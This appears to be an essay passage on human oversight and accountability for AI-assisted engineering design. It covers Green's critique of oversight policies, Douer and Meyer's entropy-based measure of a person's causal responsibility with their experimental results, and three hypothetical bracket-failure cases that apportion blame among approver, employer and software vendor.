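Ben Green studied 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that such policies can make matters worse, because people often cannot do the oversight the policies require, yet a person's presence makes a poor tool look acceptable. On this view, requiring an engineer's signature could help a company adopt an agent it should have rejected.

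The usual reply is that an approver can refuse a design and, unlike someone supervising a running system, can take time to decide. Matthias's responsibility gap is also narrower for a design. An AI agent may be unpredictable, but a bracket it designed does not change its behaviour after approval. Engineers can measure the bracket, calculate its strength and test it, though half a million lines of code are harder to check.

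The right to refuse does little for an approver under the kind of pressure reported at Boeing. Authority alone is not enough either. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off an AI's recommendations, and so has little control. An employer that wants a responsible approver has to provide the time, information and training the job needs.

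Blaming one party also does not make the others less to blame. For the same failure, a licensing board can discipline an approver for skipping a check, a court can order the employer to pay for setting an impossible deadline, and a regulator can make the vendor fix its software.

To answer Green's criticism, a company needs evidence that its oversight works. Before adopting a tool, it could plant known errors in some designs and count how many the approvers find, much as researchers did with radiotherapy plans. If the approvers miss too many, their approval is a poor reason to use the tool.

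### Measuring how much the person contributed

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, propose a way to calculate how much a person adds to a decision made with an automated aid. They define the person's share of causal responsibility as

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

where X is the person's decision and Y is the aid's recommendation. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

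H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is 1 bit when a decision is equally likely to go either way and 0 when it is certain. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains about the person's decision once the aid's recommendation is known. If this uncertainty is high, the decision must depend on something besides the aid.

Suppose a design tool recommends accepting half of all brackets and rejecting the other half, and the approver agrees with it 90% of the time in both cases. The approver also accepts half of the brackets overall, so H(X) is 1. Once the recommendation is known, there is a 90% chance of one decision and a 10% chance of the other:

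H(X|Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47

The approver's share is therefore 47%. It falls to 8% if the approver agrees 99% of the time, and to zero if the approver always agrees.

In the first of two experiments, Douer and Meyer had 60 students sort factory items into intact and defective ones by judging the length of a rectangle on a screen. An automated aid also classified each item, correctly 69% of the time in its poor version and 87% in its good one. The lengths were easy to tell apart for half of the students and hard for the rest. Douer and Meyer compared the students' actual share of responsibility with the share they would have had if they had made the best possible use of the aid.

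| Task and aid | Best possible use of the aid | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task, poor aid | 87% | 85% |
| Easy task, good aid | 47% | 60% |
| Hard task, poor aid | 69% | 77% |
| Hard task, good aid | 12% | 46% |

The largest difference was in the last row, where the students overestimated their own ability and would have done better by following the aid. In the second experiment, 30 other students had a share of 43% in the same conditions. Relying too little on the aid is the opposite of automation bias, and it shows that a larger human contribution does not always improve the result.

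Afterwards, the students rated how much they had relied on the aid and how much it had helped. Their average ratings closely followed their measured contributions, but the correlation of 0.94 is imprecise because it is based on only six pairs of averages. The students also learned immediately whether each answer was right, whereas an approver may never find out. The aid's apparent quality affected the ratings more than the students' actual contributions did.

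These questions were about contribution, not blame. Students in the first experiment rated their own contribution at 2.5 out of 7 when they had the hard task and the good aid. When asked whether a person using that aid remains responsible for the process, they gave an average of 4.3. The questions were worded differently, so the comparison is rough, but some students apparently thought that a person can contribute little and still be responsible.

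### Should a small contribution reduce accountability?

Douer and Meyer warn that people could face blame or legal liability for outcomes they contributed very little to. They add that their measure describes averages and cannot determine who was at fault for a single event.

The measure has another limitation for approval, because it counts how often people depart from the aid's advice, whatever their reasons. Suppose three approvers use the same excellent tool. The first, who is the only one doing the job properly, checks every design for a day and always agrees with the tool, so the share is zero. The second accepts every recommendation without looking, which also gives a share of zero. The third ignores the tool and tosses a coin, which gives a share of 100%.

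If doing only a small share of the work made approvers less accountable, they could protect themselves by checking less. A lifeguard may go a whole summer without entering the water but is still accountable for falling asleep on duty. An approver likewise accepts a duty to look for bad designs, and that duty matters even if the tool is nearly always right.

When the share is small, someone should therefore find out why the approver changed so little. The approver may have checked properly and found nothing wrong, or may have neglected the check, or the employer may have made checking impossible. Only some of these explanations excuse the approver.

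### Three versions of the same failure

In all three versions of the mechanic's case below, the bracket cracks because the corner where the arm meets the base plate has a radius of 2 mm instead of 5 mm, and a European court applies the new directive and finds the bracket defective. The company that made it therefore owes the mechanic compensation in each version, but the approver's position changes.

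**The approver skipped the check.** The design tool's list of changes showed that the corner had shrunk. The approver had a free afternoon but signed without opening the list. This is probably negligent, and a licensing board would have good grounds to discipline the approver. A criminal conviction would normally need something worse, such as knowing that the corner was dangerous and releasing the bracket anyway. The crumple-zone argument does not help the approver, who contributed almost nothing to the design only because they chose not to look. The vendor has a good defence because its tool displayed the change. The employer should still ask why its procedure let anyone sign without opening the list.

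**The approver had too little time.** The same list was available, but at noon a manager sent the approver 40 revised parts to release by five o'clock. The approver had seven and a half minutes for each part, and a proper check took two hours. Most of the blame belongs to the employer, which set a workload nobody could manage. But the approver could have refused, or released only the parts that someone had checked. NSPE's ethics board took a similar view of the overloaded chief engineer in Case 86-2.

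How much blame an approver deserves depends on the consequences they would have faced for refusing. An approver who asked in writing for more time, and whose manager threatened to fire them, fits Elish's description much better than one who never objected. Both still signed a false statement that the evidence was sufficient.

**The approver could not have found the fault.** The drawing and the list of changes both showed a 5 mm corner, and the approver checked them carefully. A hidden software fault then wrote 2 mm into the file that controlled the milling machine. The approver was not careless and should not face a penalty. The mechanic has a stronger case against the vendor here than in the other versions, because the software produced a file that did not match its own drawing. The vendor's disclaimer would not defeat that claim, though it might stop the employer from recovering its costs.

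In most cases, the directive allows a defence that the employer could use if nobody could have discovered the defect, judged by the most advanced knowledge available at the time rather than by what the company knew. The defence should fail here because measuring the finished bracket would have revealed the corner.

The approver still has to explain the decision to the investigators, including which files the check covered. If other brackets came from the same software, the approver should also help find them and withdraw their release before another one cracks.
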